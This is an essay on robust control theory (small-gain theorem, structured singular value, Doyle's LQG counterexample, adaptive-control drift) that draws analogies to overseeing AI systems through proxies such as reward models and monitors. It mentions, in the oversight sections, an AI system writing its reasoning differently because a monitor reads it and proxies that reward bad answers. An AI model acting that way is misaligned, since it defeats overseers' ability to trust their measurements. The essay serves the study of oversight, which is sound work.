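# Robust control and the oversight of AI systems through approximate models

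## How robust control handles a model that is only approximately right

Robust control is the branch of engineering that designs feedback for systems whose behaviour engineers know only to within a bounded error. It took shape in the late 1970s and the 1980s, partly as a criticism of design methods that treated the mathematical model of a machine as exact. Its results guarantee that a controller designed on the model will also keep the real system stable, provided the two differ by no more than a stated amount.

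People who oversee AI systems are in a similar position. A company that trains a chatbot cannot have people read every answer, so it scores most of them with a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements. A safety team reads the text a model writes while it reasons, or runs a set of tests, and infers how the system will behave elsewhere. In each case the evaluator works with a proxy, something visible that stands in for the behaviour or objective that matters, and the proxy is wrong to some degree. The evaluator needs to know enough about that error to act on the proxy safely. Control engineers have worked out precisely what they need to know about the error in their own systems, and it involves more than the error's size.

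### Feedback, gain and stability

Control engineers use the word "plant" for the system they want to control. In a heated house, the plant is the furnace together with the rooms. Its input is the fuel supply and its output is the temperature. A controller, here the thermostat, measures the output and uses it to set the next input. This makes a closed loop, because each change in the fuel supply affects the temperature that the thermostat measures next. A furnace on a timer runs in open loop, because the temperature of the rooms has no effect on the timer.

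Feedback lets people control systems they understand badly. In *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2019) lists among its merits that it reduces the effect of disturbances and makes good systems out of bad components. The first drawback he lists is that it can cause instability. For example, when a shower has a long pipe, a bather who finds the water cold can turn the tap too far before the heat arrives, then overcorrect in the other direction.

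A designer calculates with a nominal model, a set of equations simple enough to handle. The difference between this model and the plant is the model error. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* distinguishes nominal stability, which holds if the model is exact, from robust stability, which must hold across an agreed range of errors.

A system is stable, as the term is used here, if bounded inputs always produce bounded outputs. Gain quantifies this property. Scherer, in *Theory of Robust Control*, defines it as the worst possible amplification, meaning the largest ratio of output size to input size over all inputs. If the gain is 1.6, the output is never more than 1.6 times as large as the input. The gain depends on how size is measured. A short spike has a high peak but little energy, while a long, faint hum has a low peak but more energy, so the same system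 has one gain for peaks and another for energy. For linear systems with fixed parameters, the choice of measure affects the gain but not whether the system is stable. Scherer warns that this does not carry over to other systems. The definition of gain does not require linearity, and Lund University's course on nonlinear control applies it to constants, matrices and nonlinear systems.

### The small-gain theorem

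Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems*, proved that a loop joining two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is less than one. Most of what follows depends on this theorem.

The proof is short. Call the systems H₁ and H₂ and their gains g₁ and g₂. Each system receives the other's output plus whatever enters from outside:

u₁ = r₁ + y₂

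u₂ = r₂ + y₁

Here u₁ and u₂ are the inputs, y₁ and y₂ the outputs, and r₁ and r₂ the outside disturbances. Write |u| for the size of a signal. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, and an output is at most the gain times the input, so

|u₁| ≤ |r₁| + g₂|u₂|

|u₂| ≤ |r₂| + g₁|u₁|

Put the lower line into the upper one and collect the terms in u₁:

(1 − g₁g₂)|u₁| ≤ |r₁| + g₂|r₂|

If g₁g₂ is less than one, the bracket is positive and both sides can be divided by it:

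|u₁| ≤ (|r₁| + g₂|r₂|) / (1 − g₁g₂)

Bounded disturbances therefore produce bounded signals inside the loop. However, collecting the terms is valid only if |u₁| is finite, which is what the argument has to prove. The usual remedy is to measure every signal only up to some time t, run the argument there, and observe that the resulting bound does not depend on t. This requires causal systems, whose present output does not depend on future input. MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) states the theorem for any causal systems of finite gain whose loop equations have a solution.

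If the gains are 0.5 and 1.6, their product is 0.8, so a disturbance r₁ produces a signal u₁ at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times its size. Following the disturbance around the loop gives the same bound. It returns at no more than 0.8 of its original size after one pass, 0.64 after two and 0.512 after three, and the series 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … adds up to 5.

If the second gain rises to 2.2, the product is 1.1, the bracket is negative, and the theorem gives no guarantee, but the loop does not necessarily fail. If H₁ multiplies its input by 0.5 and H₂ by −2.2, both instantly, then u₁ = r₁ − 1.1u₁, so u₁ = r₁/2.1, and the loop roughly halves the disturbance. Adding a one-second delay to the loop leaves the gains unchanged, but the signal then returns every second 10% larger with its sign reversed, and it never stops growing.

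The requirement that both systems be stable on their own is easy to overlook. Dahleh and colleagues construct a loop in which one output responds stably to one outside input, but a disturbance entering at the other point grows without limit. One of the two systems is unstable on its own, and the other happens to cancel that instability along the path an inspector would probably check.

### Putting a size on the model error

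To use the theorem, an engineer splits the true plant into the part she knows and the part she does not:

P = P₀(1 + WΔ)

P is the plant, P₀ is the nominal model, and Δ (delta) is any stable system with gain at most 1. The weight W scales Δ. In *Robust Control*, Wu requires |W| to be at least the relative error, |P − P₀|/|P₀|, at every frequency. The uncertainty set is the set of all plants that the formula produces as Δ varies.

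Frequency matters because a linear system responds to a steady sine wave with a sine wave of the same frequency, larger or smaller and shifted in time, and a model can be right about this response for slow waves and wrong for fast ones. Dahleh and colleagues describe this as the common case. Engineers may leave out the fast behaviour because it was not worth the effort of measuring, or because it is awkward to carry through the design even though they understand it well.

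Two of their cases show how to find W. If a plant's amplification lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the nominal value is the midpoint, 1, and W is 0.5 at all frequencies. If the model ignores a delay of up to a tenth of a second, the relative error is close to zero for slow signals and reaches 100% at about 1.7 cycles per second and 200% at 5 cycles per second, where the delay turns the wave upside down.

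The set defined by this formula contains plants of any complexity, so it is nearly always larger than the range of plants the engineer believes possible. Because Δ must be stable, the nominal model must already include any instability in the real plant. If it misses one, the real plant lies outside the set, however large a W the engineer picks. Other ways of writing the error remove this restriction, and each has its own version of the test below.

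### The robust stability test

Cut the loop at Δ. On one side is Δ, with gain at most 1. On the other is everything else: the nominal plant, the controller K and the weight W. A signal that leaves Δ comes back to it multiplied by −WT, where

T = P₀K / (1 + P₀K)

T is the nominal closed-loop response, meaning the way the output would follow a command if the model were exact. By the small-gain theorem the loop is stable for every plant in the set if it is stable for the nominal one and

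|WT| < 1 at every frequency.

If T peaks at 1.25, then W must stay below 1/1.25 = 0.8 at that frequency, so the loop tolerates any relative error below 80% there. The margin is one divided by the highest value of |WT|, which is the factor by which the error could exceed the engineer's estimate before the guarantee no longer holds. In 1978, John Doyle showed with a counterexample that designing the best possible controller for the nominal model does not guarantee any margin.

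The formula implies that the more closely a loop follows commands, the less model error it can tolerate. At frequencies where it follows them closely, T is near 1, so the loop cannot tolerate a relative error of 100%. Where the model's error is larger than that, the engineer has to reduce T, which amounts to giving up control at those frequencies.

NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a workshop lecture, gives an example in which the model is accurate to within 10% for slow signals and gets worse above 2 radians per second. A modest controller, effective up to about 6 radians per second, gives |WT| a peak of 0.3, and so a margin of 3.3. A faster controller, effective up to 30, gives a peak of 1.4 and fails the robust stability test. This peak occurs at 199 radians per second, where T is only about 0.14 but the model may be wrong by a factor of almost ten. The faster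 design still looks healthy by the older measure of phase margin, the extra shift in timing that a loop can absorb, which is 76 degrees.

A controller may have to be much slower to pass the test. Dahleh and colleagues model a flexible beam turned by a motor as if it were rigid, and design a controller that settles in about a third of a second. The real beam also bends. When they treat the bending as model error, the controller fails the test from about 3 to 70 radians per second, and they report that it is unstable on a fuller model with one bending mode. The loop is actually stable if the bending term is added to the rigid one, as in their formula, and unstable if it is subtracted. The test has to cover both cases because it bounds only the size of the error. Their replacement controller passes, but it responds exactly a thousand times more slowly, taking minutes instead of a fraction of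 a second.

The test is exact when only the size of the error is known. If |WT| reaches 1 or more at some frequency, there is a Δ with gain at most 1 that scales and delays a wave of that frequency so that it returns to its starting point at its original size and in step with itself. The wave then sustains itself and the loop never settles. NASA points out that this Δ can be a plain attenuation followed by a delay. For the fast controller above, the lecture constructs a destabilising Δ of size 0.70, which makes the loop oscillate at 199 radians per second. NASA suggests running such a Δ in a detailed simulation. This is sensible because a failed test shows only that the controller fails to stabilise some plant in the set, which may not be the actual plant.

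The derivation of the small-gain bound does not assume that Δ is linear, and Dahleh and colleagues leave the nonlinear version as an exercise. The guarantee holds as long as the gain of Δ stays within the bound, even if Δ is nonlinear, changes over time, or is chosen by an opponent who watches the loop and picks the worst value at every instant. Results about linear loops do not usually extend this far. According to a Lund University lecture, two well-known conjectures, Aizerman's of 1949 and Kalman's of 1957, are false. In both, the stability of a loop with a nonlinear element was inferred from the stability of the loops obtained by replacing that element with constant gains.

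### Structured error, and what μ costs

Because the test uses only the size of the error, it takes no account of anything else the engineer knows. She may know that the error shifts a wave by no more than 30 degrees, or that there are two separate errors in different places. Dahleh and colleagues note that in both situations a loop can fail the test even though no error consistent with what she knows would destabilise it.

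How much error a loop tolerates can depend greatly on the form the error takes. In *Structured Uncertainties*, Recht (2026) gives an example with several interacting channels. The loop tolerates an error of size 2 if the error scales all channels by the same factor, but only 0.004 if the error can be any matrix, which allows it to mix channels.

Doyle introduced a measure for the cases in between, the structured singular value, written μ. *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design* (Doyle, 1985) makes it central to analysis and design. At each frequency, μ is one divided by the size of the smallest Δ of the permitted structure that destabilises the loop. The loop is robustly stable if μ stays below 1 at every frequency. If no structure is imposed on Δ, μ equals the ordinary gain and the condition reduces to the small-gain test.

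NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025) includes a plant with a vibration at 13 radians per second, whose frequency and damping are known only to within 20%. One controller acts only at frequencies well below the vibration's. Another contains a notch, a filter tuned to the vibration, and has the better phase margin, 65 degrees against 55. But μ analysis shows that the first controller tolerates errors of about 63% in the two parameters, while the notch design tolerates only about 3.7% because its filter is tuned to the model's estimate of the vibration.

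Someone still has to decide which structure the model's errors actually have. In another of NASA's examples, a two-channel loop has a margin of almost 2.0 against independent errors in the channels, which on the scale used there means that it survives nearly any change of gain and any phase shift up to 90 degrees. Against arbitrary errors the margin is 0.196, and the destabilising Δ leaks the first input into the second output. NASA leaves the engineer to judge whether such a leak is physically possible, which no computation on the model can determine.

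μ is also hard to compute. Fu, in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable*, recalls that the problem is NP-hard, so that any general algorithm is likely to need a running time that explodes with the number of uncertainties in the worst case. When the uncertain quantities are real parameters, such as masses or frequencies, Fu proves something stronger: unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an estimate within any fixed factor of the truth, nor even within a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For complex-valued error the position is better, since a fast method gives an upper bound that is off by at most a factor proportional to the size.

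These are worst cases, and Fu says they should not end the search for useful algorithms. In practice, software computes lower and upper bounds on the answer. For the notch controller, the bounds on the margin were 0.1858 and 0.1874, which are close enough for practical purposes. Wu adds that the standard upper bound is exact for up to three separate blocks of otherwise arbitrary complex error. Researchers are still looking for descriptions of error that keep more information than size alone without becoming unmanageable. *Symmetry Is Almost All You Need* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes the uncertainty by regions in the plane.

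In its standard form, μ applies to linear error that does not change over time. An engineer who replaces the small-gain test with the μ test gains precision but loses protection against nonlinear or hostile error, which is usually worthwhile for a beam.

### From controllers to overseers

The terms carry over to AI oversight as follows.

| In control | In oversight | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Plant, P | The AI system, or the true objective | How a language model behaves in use |
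| Nominal model, P₀ | The proxy | Scores from a reward model; test results |
| Model error, Δ scaled by W | The gap between proxy and truth | Bad answers that score well |
| Uncertainty set | Every gap the overseer must allow for | All errors up to a stated size |
| Controller, K | What the overseer does with the reading | Retraining, blocking, restricting |
| Margin | How much worse the proxy could be before the guarantee lapses | A factor of 3.3 in NASA's first design |

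How much an overseer needs to know about a proxy's error depends on how she uses the proxy. Suppose an auditor tests a model once, finds a failure rate of 2%, and knows the test is off by at most one percentage point. If the limit is 5%, the model passes, because its true failure rate is at most 3%. A bound on the error is enough here because the auditor's verdict does not change what she measured.

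An overseer may instead correct the model repeatedly, measuring it before each correction. Let x be the distance between the model's readiness to refuse requests and the right level, positive if it refuses too little and negative if it refuses too much. The proxy gives a reading of x(1 + δ), where δ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the overseer shifts the model by k times the reading. The remaining error after one correction is x(1 − k(1 + δ)).

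With k = 1 the remainder is −δx, so the fault shrinks by at least half in every round, even if an opponent chooses a new δ each time. With k = 1.6 and an exact proxy, each correction would shrink the fault to 0.6 of its size. But if δ stays at 0.5, the factor is −1.4, and the model swings between refusing too little and refusing too much, by a larger margin each time. Both overseers have the same proxy with the same error bound, but only the one using k = 1 is safe. The robust stability test gives the same result. For k = 1 the nominal response T peaks at 1, so the loop stays stable for any error below 100%. For k = 1.6 it peaks at 4, so the loop is only guaranteed to stay stable for errors below 25%.

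A proxy's accuracy in open loop is a poor guide to how well it will work in a closed loop. Recht (2026) points out in *Small World Models* that feedback can make two very different systems behave identically, and can also make systems that looked alike without it behave differently. He credits Åström with an example of the second effect, in which a filter between the controller and the plant slightly weakens the frequencies needed for stability. Recht doubts that such cases are common in small robotics projects, but he doesn't extend that doubt to complex aerospace systems. He advises that whoever builds a model should know it will be used in a feedback loop. A reward model's agreement with human raters on a fixed set of answers is an open-loop measurement, so it doesn't establish how well the reward model will work once another model is trained against it.

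A guarantee of the small-gain kind, for an overseer who acts on a proxy and then measures again, needs four conditions:

1. The error has a finite bound.
2. The bound holds wherever the loop takes the system.
3. The overseer knows the gain of the rest of the loop, or at least an upper limit on it.
4. The error stays within the bound when the overseer acts.

An engineer can often establish all of these for a beam. She shakes it at each frequency and records how far it departs from the model, and she knows the controller's gain because she designed the controller. In an AI system, the gain of the rest of the loop includes how training changes the model in response to a score, and nobody designed that response to have a known gain. The nearest equivalent of this gain for a neural network on its own is its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in output and the change in input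 that caused it.

The conditions on where and when the bound holds are easy to confuse. A beam tested at small deflections may bend further under a vigorous controller, into a range where nobody has compared it with the model. A language model trained towards high scores may start to write answers unlike any that the raters saw. In both cases the loop has moved to a part of the relation between proxy and truth that no one measured, though the relation itself has not changed.

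Oversight can also change how well the model matches the system. An AI system might write its reasoning differently because a monitor reads it, whereas a beam's stiffness does not change when someone installs a controller. An error bound measured before the monitor was installed would then describe only the system's earlier behavior. The robustness guarantee holds even for an adversarial Δ, provided its gain is at most 1. It does not cover a system that can raise the gain above 1, so an overseer who relies on the theorem needs evidence about the system itself to rule that out.

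## An optimal controller with no margin for model error

Before 1975, most research on control aimed at optimality. The designer wrote down a model of the plant, a description of the random disturbances and a cost, and a computer found the controller with the lowest expected cost. The best-known version, LQG, assumes a linear plant, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, recall that the results were disappointing when engineers tried LQG on realistic problems. In simulations of moderately rough seas, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly, and a design study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also went poorly. They attribute these problems to a neglect of stability margins.

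John Doyle, then at Honeywell, published a counterexample to such designs in a two-page note, *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978). Its entire abstract reads "There are none."

### Acting on an estimate as if it were the truth

The state of a plant is the set of variables that, together with the inputs, determine what it does next. For a cart on a track, these are its position and velocity. If sensors report every state variable exactly, the optimal controller multiplies each by a fixed number and adds the results. This full-information regulator has good margins for any plant. MIT's lecture handout *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) gives them as better than 60 degrees of phase and a factor of 2 (6 decibels) in gain. The loop stays stable however far the gain rises, and even if it falls by half.

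This guarantee can fail when the cost penalises the inputs jointly instead of one by one. In *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980) construct a two-input plant where such a cost gives the full-information regulator an arbitrarily small margin. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) show in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* that the guarantee also disappears when the controller acts at discrete time steps instead of continuously.

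Real plants seldom have a sensor for every state variable, and the sensors they have are noisy. LQG therefore adds a Kalman filter, a copy of the model that runs alongside the plant and receives the same control signal. The filter predicts what the sensor should read and corrects its estimate of the state in proportion to the difference between prediction and reading. The controller uses this estimate just as the full-information regulator would use the true state. If the model is exact, no other controller has a lower expected cost.

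Lehtomaki and colleagues prove that the margins would remain after the substitution if the filter's model changed whenever the plant did, and they call this assumption restrictive. In practice, the plant drifts or never quite matched its description, and the filter keeps using the old model.

### Doyle's example

The plant has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, one input u and one sensor reading y. A dot marks a rate of change:

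ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w is a random disturbance of intensity σ that pushes both variables equally, and v is sensor noise of intensity 1. Without control, the state grows exponentially. The true strength of the input is m, and the designer's model has m = 1. The controller is designed to minimize the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so with a large q the designer cares much more about reducing deviations than about limiting control effort.

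The optimal controller is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where x̂₁ and x̂₂ are the filter's estimates. The filter corrects both estimates at a rate of d times the difference between y and x̂₁. The two gains are

f = 2 + √(4 + q)

d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Suppose the true m is not 1. Leaving out the noise, the estimation errors e₁ = x₁ − x̂₁ and e₂ = x₂ − x̂₂ obey

ė₁ = e₂ + (1 − d)e₁

ė₂ = e₂ − d·e₁ + (m − 1)u

The last term vanishes when m = 1, so the errors die away whatever the controller does. If m differs from 1, every control action disturbs the estimate, which changes the next control action. The wrong input gain creates a feedback path that is missing from the designer's calculation.

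The full loop has four variables, two real and two estimated. It is stable only if all the coefficients of a certain fourth-degree polynomial are positive. Two of those coefficients depend on m, which gives Doyle's two necessary conditions:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

If q = σ = 60, then f and d are both 2 + √64 = 10, and the conditions become 16 + 200(m − 1) > 0 and 1 + 100(1 − m) > 0. The loop can be stable only for m between 0.92 and 1.01. (A complete stability test raises the lower limit to about 0.93.) An input 1% stronger than the model assumes is enough to make the optimal design lose stability. The failure can also be slow. If time is in seconds and the input is 2% too strong, a deviation eventually doubles about every 16 seconds, which could easily go unnoticed in a short trial.

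When both state variables are measured exactly, the loop with the same plant and the same f = 10 is stable for every m above 0.2. The robust stability test gives a consistent result. Measured at the plant's input, T peaks at 1.25 with full information and at 100 with the filter, so the tolerated relative error falls from 80% to 1%.

Doyle's plant is unstable without a controller, but he says stable plants with the same defect are easy to construct. Lee and colleagues give one for a controller acting in discrete steps.

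### Why optimising harder shrinks the margin

Doyle's second condition sets an upper limit of 1 + 1/(df) on m. Raising q increases f, and raising σ increases d, so raising either q or σ lowers the limit.

| q and σ | f and d | With full information, stable for | With the filter, unstable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 4 | m above 0.5 | m above 1.0625 |
| 60 | 10 | m above 0.2 | m above 1.01 |
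| 10,000 | 102 | m above 0.02 | m above 1.0001 |

Designing for tighter control widens the range of safe input gains when the controller has full information, but narrows it when the controller relies on the filter. Whatever the values of q and σ, the filter-based loop becomes unstable if the input is more than 6.25% too strong. Doyle remarks that control engineers' folklore had recommended both a smaller penalty on control and a larger assumed disturbance as ad hoc ways to make a loop less sensitive.

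This happens because the cost function averages over random noise but treats the plant's equations as exact. Noise comes from outside and has the same strength whatever the controller does, while the error from a wrong input gain m grows in proportion to the controller's own action. The cost function does not include tolerance of a wrong m, so the optimisation will give up any amount of that tolerance for a slightly lower cost.

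Controllers found without the LQG formulas can be fragile too. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) applied a learning algorithm to a version of Doyle's problem. The algorithm adjusts a controller to raise its reward and doesn't use a model to construct the controller. They ran the search from 30,000 random starting points. The best controller had an LQG cost 8.3% above the true optimum and was stable only for input gains between 0.963 and 1.011. More data would not have helped, because they computed each expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from trial runs.

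The other example is a simplified flexible aircraft. Across 25 searches, the best controllers had costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, close to the optimum of 0.0072. Their disk margins, which combine tolerance of gain and phase changes in one number, ranged from 1.013 to 1.31, where 1 means no tolerance. Controllers with nearly equal costs therefore differed greatly in how much model error they could tolerate.

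Lee and colleagues ask how much data an engineer needs to learn a good controller for such a plant. In their discrete-time variant of Doyle's example, they reduce the sensor noise and the penalty on control together. The optimal cost approaches a constant, but the extra cost from a small model error grows without bound, so better sensors make the learning problem harder. Once the noise and penalty are small, reducing both a hundredfold increases the extra cost about a thousandfold. If the designer has also fixed another part of the input model at a wrong value, more data does not remove the resulting cost. Lee and colleagues call the example contrived, but they say similar sensitivity appears in systems that respond strongly in some directions and weakly in others.

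### Fictitious noise and its price

Doyle suggested at the end of his note that the designer could add noise to the filter's model that does not exist in the plant, giving up some estimation accuracy in return for margin. A year later, *Robustness with observers* (Doyle and Stein, 1979) described an adjustment procedure that makes the loop behave as closely as desired to the full-information loop. Engineers came to call this approach loop transfer recovery.

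The fictitious noise has to enter where the control signal does, in the equation for x₂ alone, so that the filter corrects its estimates for the kind of error that a wrong m causes. Making w stronger instead shrinks the margins, as the table shows, and Venkataraman and Seiler confirm that this also happens in their version. The disturbance w pushes x₁ and x₂ equally, which has almost no effect on the sensor reading at very low frequencies, where an input that is too strong destabilises the loop.

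When q = σ = 60, adding fictitious noise of intensity 99 at the input raises the upper limit on m from 1.01 to 1.09 and moves the lower limit down to 0.74. With m = 1, it also raises the original objective, which the controller is meant to minimize, by 63%. Noise of intensity 10,000 raises the upper limit to 1.55 and makes the objective almost ten times what it was. A designer who is sure of m to within half a percent would be foolish to accept such an increase, but one who might be wrong by 20% has to accept a higher value to get more margin, or choose a different design.

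According to Lehtomaki and colleagues, the procedure works only for minimum-phase plants, which excludes plants such as one that first moves the wrong way when given a command. It also restores the margins at the plant's input or at its output, but not necessarily at both. For learned controllers, Venkataraman and Seiler use a more direct remedy. They randomly scale the input by up to 40% in either direction during training, which widens the margins but raises the control cost.

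Doyle concluded that LQG designers, like users of the older methods, must test the margins of each design. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) tell students to use the time the method saves to check that the controller is good. Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, goes further and calls the margins of optimal control "a bit of a mathematical illusion", since they vanish once the state has to be estimated. This criticism is fair to the guarantee but too harsh on individual designs, because some LQG controllers, as Lehtomaki and colleagues note, have better margins than their full-information counterparts. They also show a published design with a phase margin below 10 degrees, and warn that such controllers can look quite reasonable in plots of their response over time.

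### What carries over to oversight

An overseer who takes a proxy's reading at face value is treating it as exact, as the LQG controller treats its estimate. With q = σ = 60, the predicted cost of Doyle's controller is 8,000 whatever the true m is, because the calculation uses m = 1 throughout. Likewise, the score that a reward model gives a chatbot does not depend on how far the reward model is from what people want. The overseer therefore cannot tell from a high score how wrong the proxy could be before acting on it does damage.

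Allowing for random noise does not protect against systematic error. If a company has ten people rate each answer instead of one, the random scatter in the ratings will shrink, but a bias that all ten share, such as a liking for confident answers, will not. LQG designers modelled noise carefully, but a small systematic error could still make their controllers fail.

The equivalent of varying m would be to alter the proxy by about as much as it might be wrong and see how much the trained system's behaviour changes. This is harder than varying m, because Doyle knew that the error was a single constant multiplying the input and could calculate that the rest of the loop amplified it a hundredfold, while an overseer who trains a language model has no comparable figure.

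The comparison is loose in other ways. Doyle's plant is linear and has two state variables, and a single counterexample gives no estimate of how often optimised systems are fragile, in engineering or in AI. The counterexample also concerns stability, which is not the same as safety. A chatbot that settles into giving subtly bad medical advice is stable, while an unstable model that swings between refusing too much and too little in successive rounds of correction may do little harm if its developers notice and stop.

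## Adaptive controllers that failed on dynamics their models left out

Doyle's controller failed because it kept using m = 1 when the true input gain was different. An adaptive controller is meant to correct such mistakes by comparing the plant's behaviour with the behaviour the designer wants and adjusting its own parameters to reduce the difference. Aircraft designers took up the idea in the 1950s because an aeroplane's response to its controls changes greatly with speed and altitude.

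By about 1980 several researchers had proved that these adaptive controllers were globally stable, meaning that all signals stay bounded whatever the starting point. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, pointed out that the proofs all assumed the model left out none of the system's dynamics, which is not true of real machines. In their simulations, one of these controllers went unstable on a system that a fixed controller could have handled easily.

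### A controller that adjusts itself

The designer in their example believes that the plant obeys

ẏ = −y + 2u

and wants it to behave like a reference model with output yₘ, which follows a command r:

ẏₘ = −3yₘ + 3r

The controller sets the input to u = αy + βr. With α = −1 and β = 1.5 the plant would match the reference model exactly, but the designer does not need to know the plant's coefficients. The controller starts from a guess and changes both parameters according to the tracking error e = y − yₘ:

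α̇ = −ye

β̇ = −re

If y and e are both positive, the output is too high, so the first rule lowers α and thereby reduces the input.

The designer does need to know some facts about the plant's structure, including an upper limit on its order (the number of state variables) and its relative degree (the number of times one must differentiate the output before the input appears). Here u appears in ẏ, so the relative degree is 1. For discrete-time controllers, the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives a similar list that includes the plant's delay in whole steps and the sign of the input's effect.

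### Why adaptation has no finite gain

Let w stand for either of the signals y and r. The adjustment rule multiplies e by w and integrates the product over time. The controller then multiplies the result by w again to form its input to the plant. Apart from the sign, the error therefore passes through

v(t) = w(t) ∫ w(τ)e(τ) dτ

with the integral running from 0 to t. Suppose that w = 1 + sin ωt and e = a sin ωt. The product we has an average of a/2, because sin² averages one half, so the integral grows roughly as at/2. The output v is then a wave whose amplitude keeps growing, although w and e stay the same size. Over T seconds the ratio of the size of v to the size of e, measured by energy, is about T/2. It is 5 after ten seconds and 50 after a hundred, and it has no upper limit.

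Rohrs and colleagues prove this for any w made of a constant and a sine wave, and show that even by itself, the step from e to the parameters has infinite gain. All the adaptive algorithms they examined multiply, integrate and then multiply again. The small-gain theorem cannot prove that a loop is stable if it contains a component with infinite gain, however small the gain of everything else.

The existing stability proofs used passivity rather than gain. A component is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has taken in. Let p be the integral above. Then ev = pṗ, and the integral of ev is p²/2, which is never negative, so the adaptation is passive whatever its gain. The loop is stable if the rest of it is passive in a slightly stricter sense, which for a linear system requires a phase shift of less than 90° at every frequency. A plant of relative degree 1 can satisfy that, but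 at high frequencies the lag approaches 180° for relative degree 2 and 270° for relative degree 3. The proofs thus depended on the plant's phase at high frequencies, where models are least accurate.

### What the simulations showed

Engineers write s for differentiation, so the nominal plant above is 2/(s + 1). The simulated plant was

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The second factor represents unmodelled dynamics, behaviour that the nominal model leaves out. It raises the relative degree to 3. Otherwise it is mild, causing a relative error of about 13% at 1 radian per second and at most about 116% at any frequency. If the designer fixes the parameters at α = −1 and β = 1.5, |WT| in the robust stability test peaks at 0.21, a margin of almost 5. The loop is stable for any fixed α between −17.0 and 0.5.

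The adaptive controller started at α = −0.65 and β = 1.14, well inside that range.

| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable after about a minute |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Looks settled, then unstable after about ten minutes |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | Looks settled, then unstable after more than ten minutes |

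At 16.1 radians per second, the lag of the plant under feedback reaches 180°. This lag and the sign reversal in the feedback together bring the error signal back in step with itself. The gain of the adaptation grows until the signal comes back larger than it started, and the loop then diverges quickly. Rohrs and colleagues note that the parameters were still well within the range where a fixed controller would have been stable. At 8 radians per second, the lag is only 133°, and the loop did not diverge.

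The failures in the last two rows have a different cause, called parameter drift. With a constant command and a disturbance at 8 radians per second, the output shows a small, steady ripple. The same ripple appears in y and in e, so their product has a positive average and α falls steadily. Averaged over the ripple, the rate of fall is a quarter of the ripple's squared amplitude, and here it never exceeds 0.15 per second. After about ten minutes, α reaches −17.0, where the feedback is too strong for the real plant.

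Reducing the disturbance only postpones the failure. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so a disturbance a tenth as large would destabilise the loop after about 16 hours. An engineer who tested the controller for an hour would see nothing wrong with its output. According to Rohrs and colleagues, filtering the output leaves the basic problem in place, and filtering the error only lowers the frequency that causes trouble.

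These failures do not contradict the stability proofs, which are correct for every plant that meets their assumptions. Researchers assumed a known relative degree because the passivity argument depends on it, but they had little evidence that real plants met this condition.

### Åström's reply

The 1983 report concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not "serious practical alternatives" to other methods. In the journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) accepted their use where engineers could switch to a backup controller known to be stable, or had another safeguard.

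In a commentary printed after the article, Åström traced the drift to a lack of information in the command and argued that infinite gain did not capture the whole problem. A constant command can determine only one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two. The output settles at the right level whenever β = 0.5 − α, so the pair −10 and 10.5 works as well as −0.65 and 1.15. Nothing holds the parameters at one point on this line, so a disturbance pushes them along it. A sine-wave command can determine both parameters if it is slow enough for the model to be accurate and strong enough to outweigh the disturbances. When designers cannot count on such a command, Åström suggested adding small test signals or switching the adaptation off, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

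Rohrs and colleagues had already argued that varied inputs are not a panacea. The command at 16.1 radians per second, which destabilised the loop, counts as sufficiently varied by the usual definition. They add that even with good inputs, a loop may tolerate extremely little model error. Still, both positions require the input's energy to lie at frequencies where the model is accurate. To arrange that, the designer needs an estimate of the model's error at each frequency, which is the same information that goes into W in robust control.

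### Repairs and their price

The best-known repairs limit the adaptation. A dead zone stops it whenever the error is smaller than the disturbance the designer expects. In the drift example, a threshold of 0.8 would have been enough, but the controller would then also not adapt to real tracking errors of up to 0.8, on a command of 2.0. Normalisation divides each adjustment by a measure of the signals' size, so that large signals do not speed up the adaptation.

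Leakage adds a constant pull on each parameter towards zero. It is simple and stops the drift, but it also pulls the parameters away from their correct values. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) adds that the remaining error depends on the unknown parameter, so the designer cannot know its size in advance.

Another option is to impose hard limits on the parameters. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that such limits keep all signals bounded, for any command, in a class of plants that includes the one Rohrs simulated. They set β to 1.5 and confined α to between −16.7 and 16.7. Under the original command at 16.1 radians per second, α took 1,377.5 seconds to reach its limit, and the loop stayed bounded. Without the limit, it became unstable. The limits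 did not guarantee good behavior, however. A value of −16.7 is within 2% of the point where a fixed controller fails, and under a constant command of 10 the loop cycled endlessly in and out of the limit. To choose 16.7, they also had to know the factor that the nominal model leaves out.

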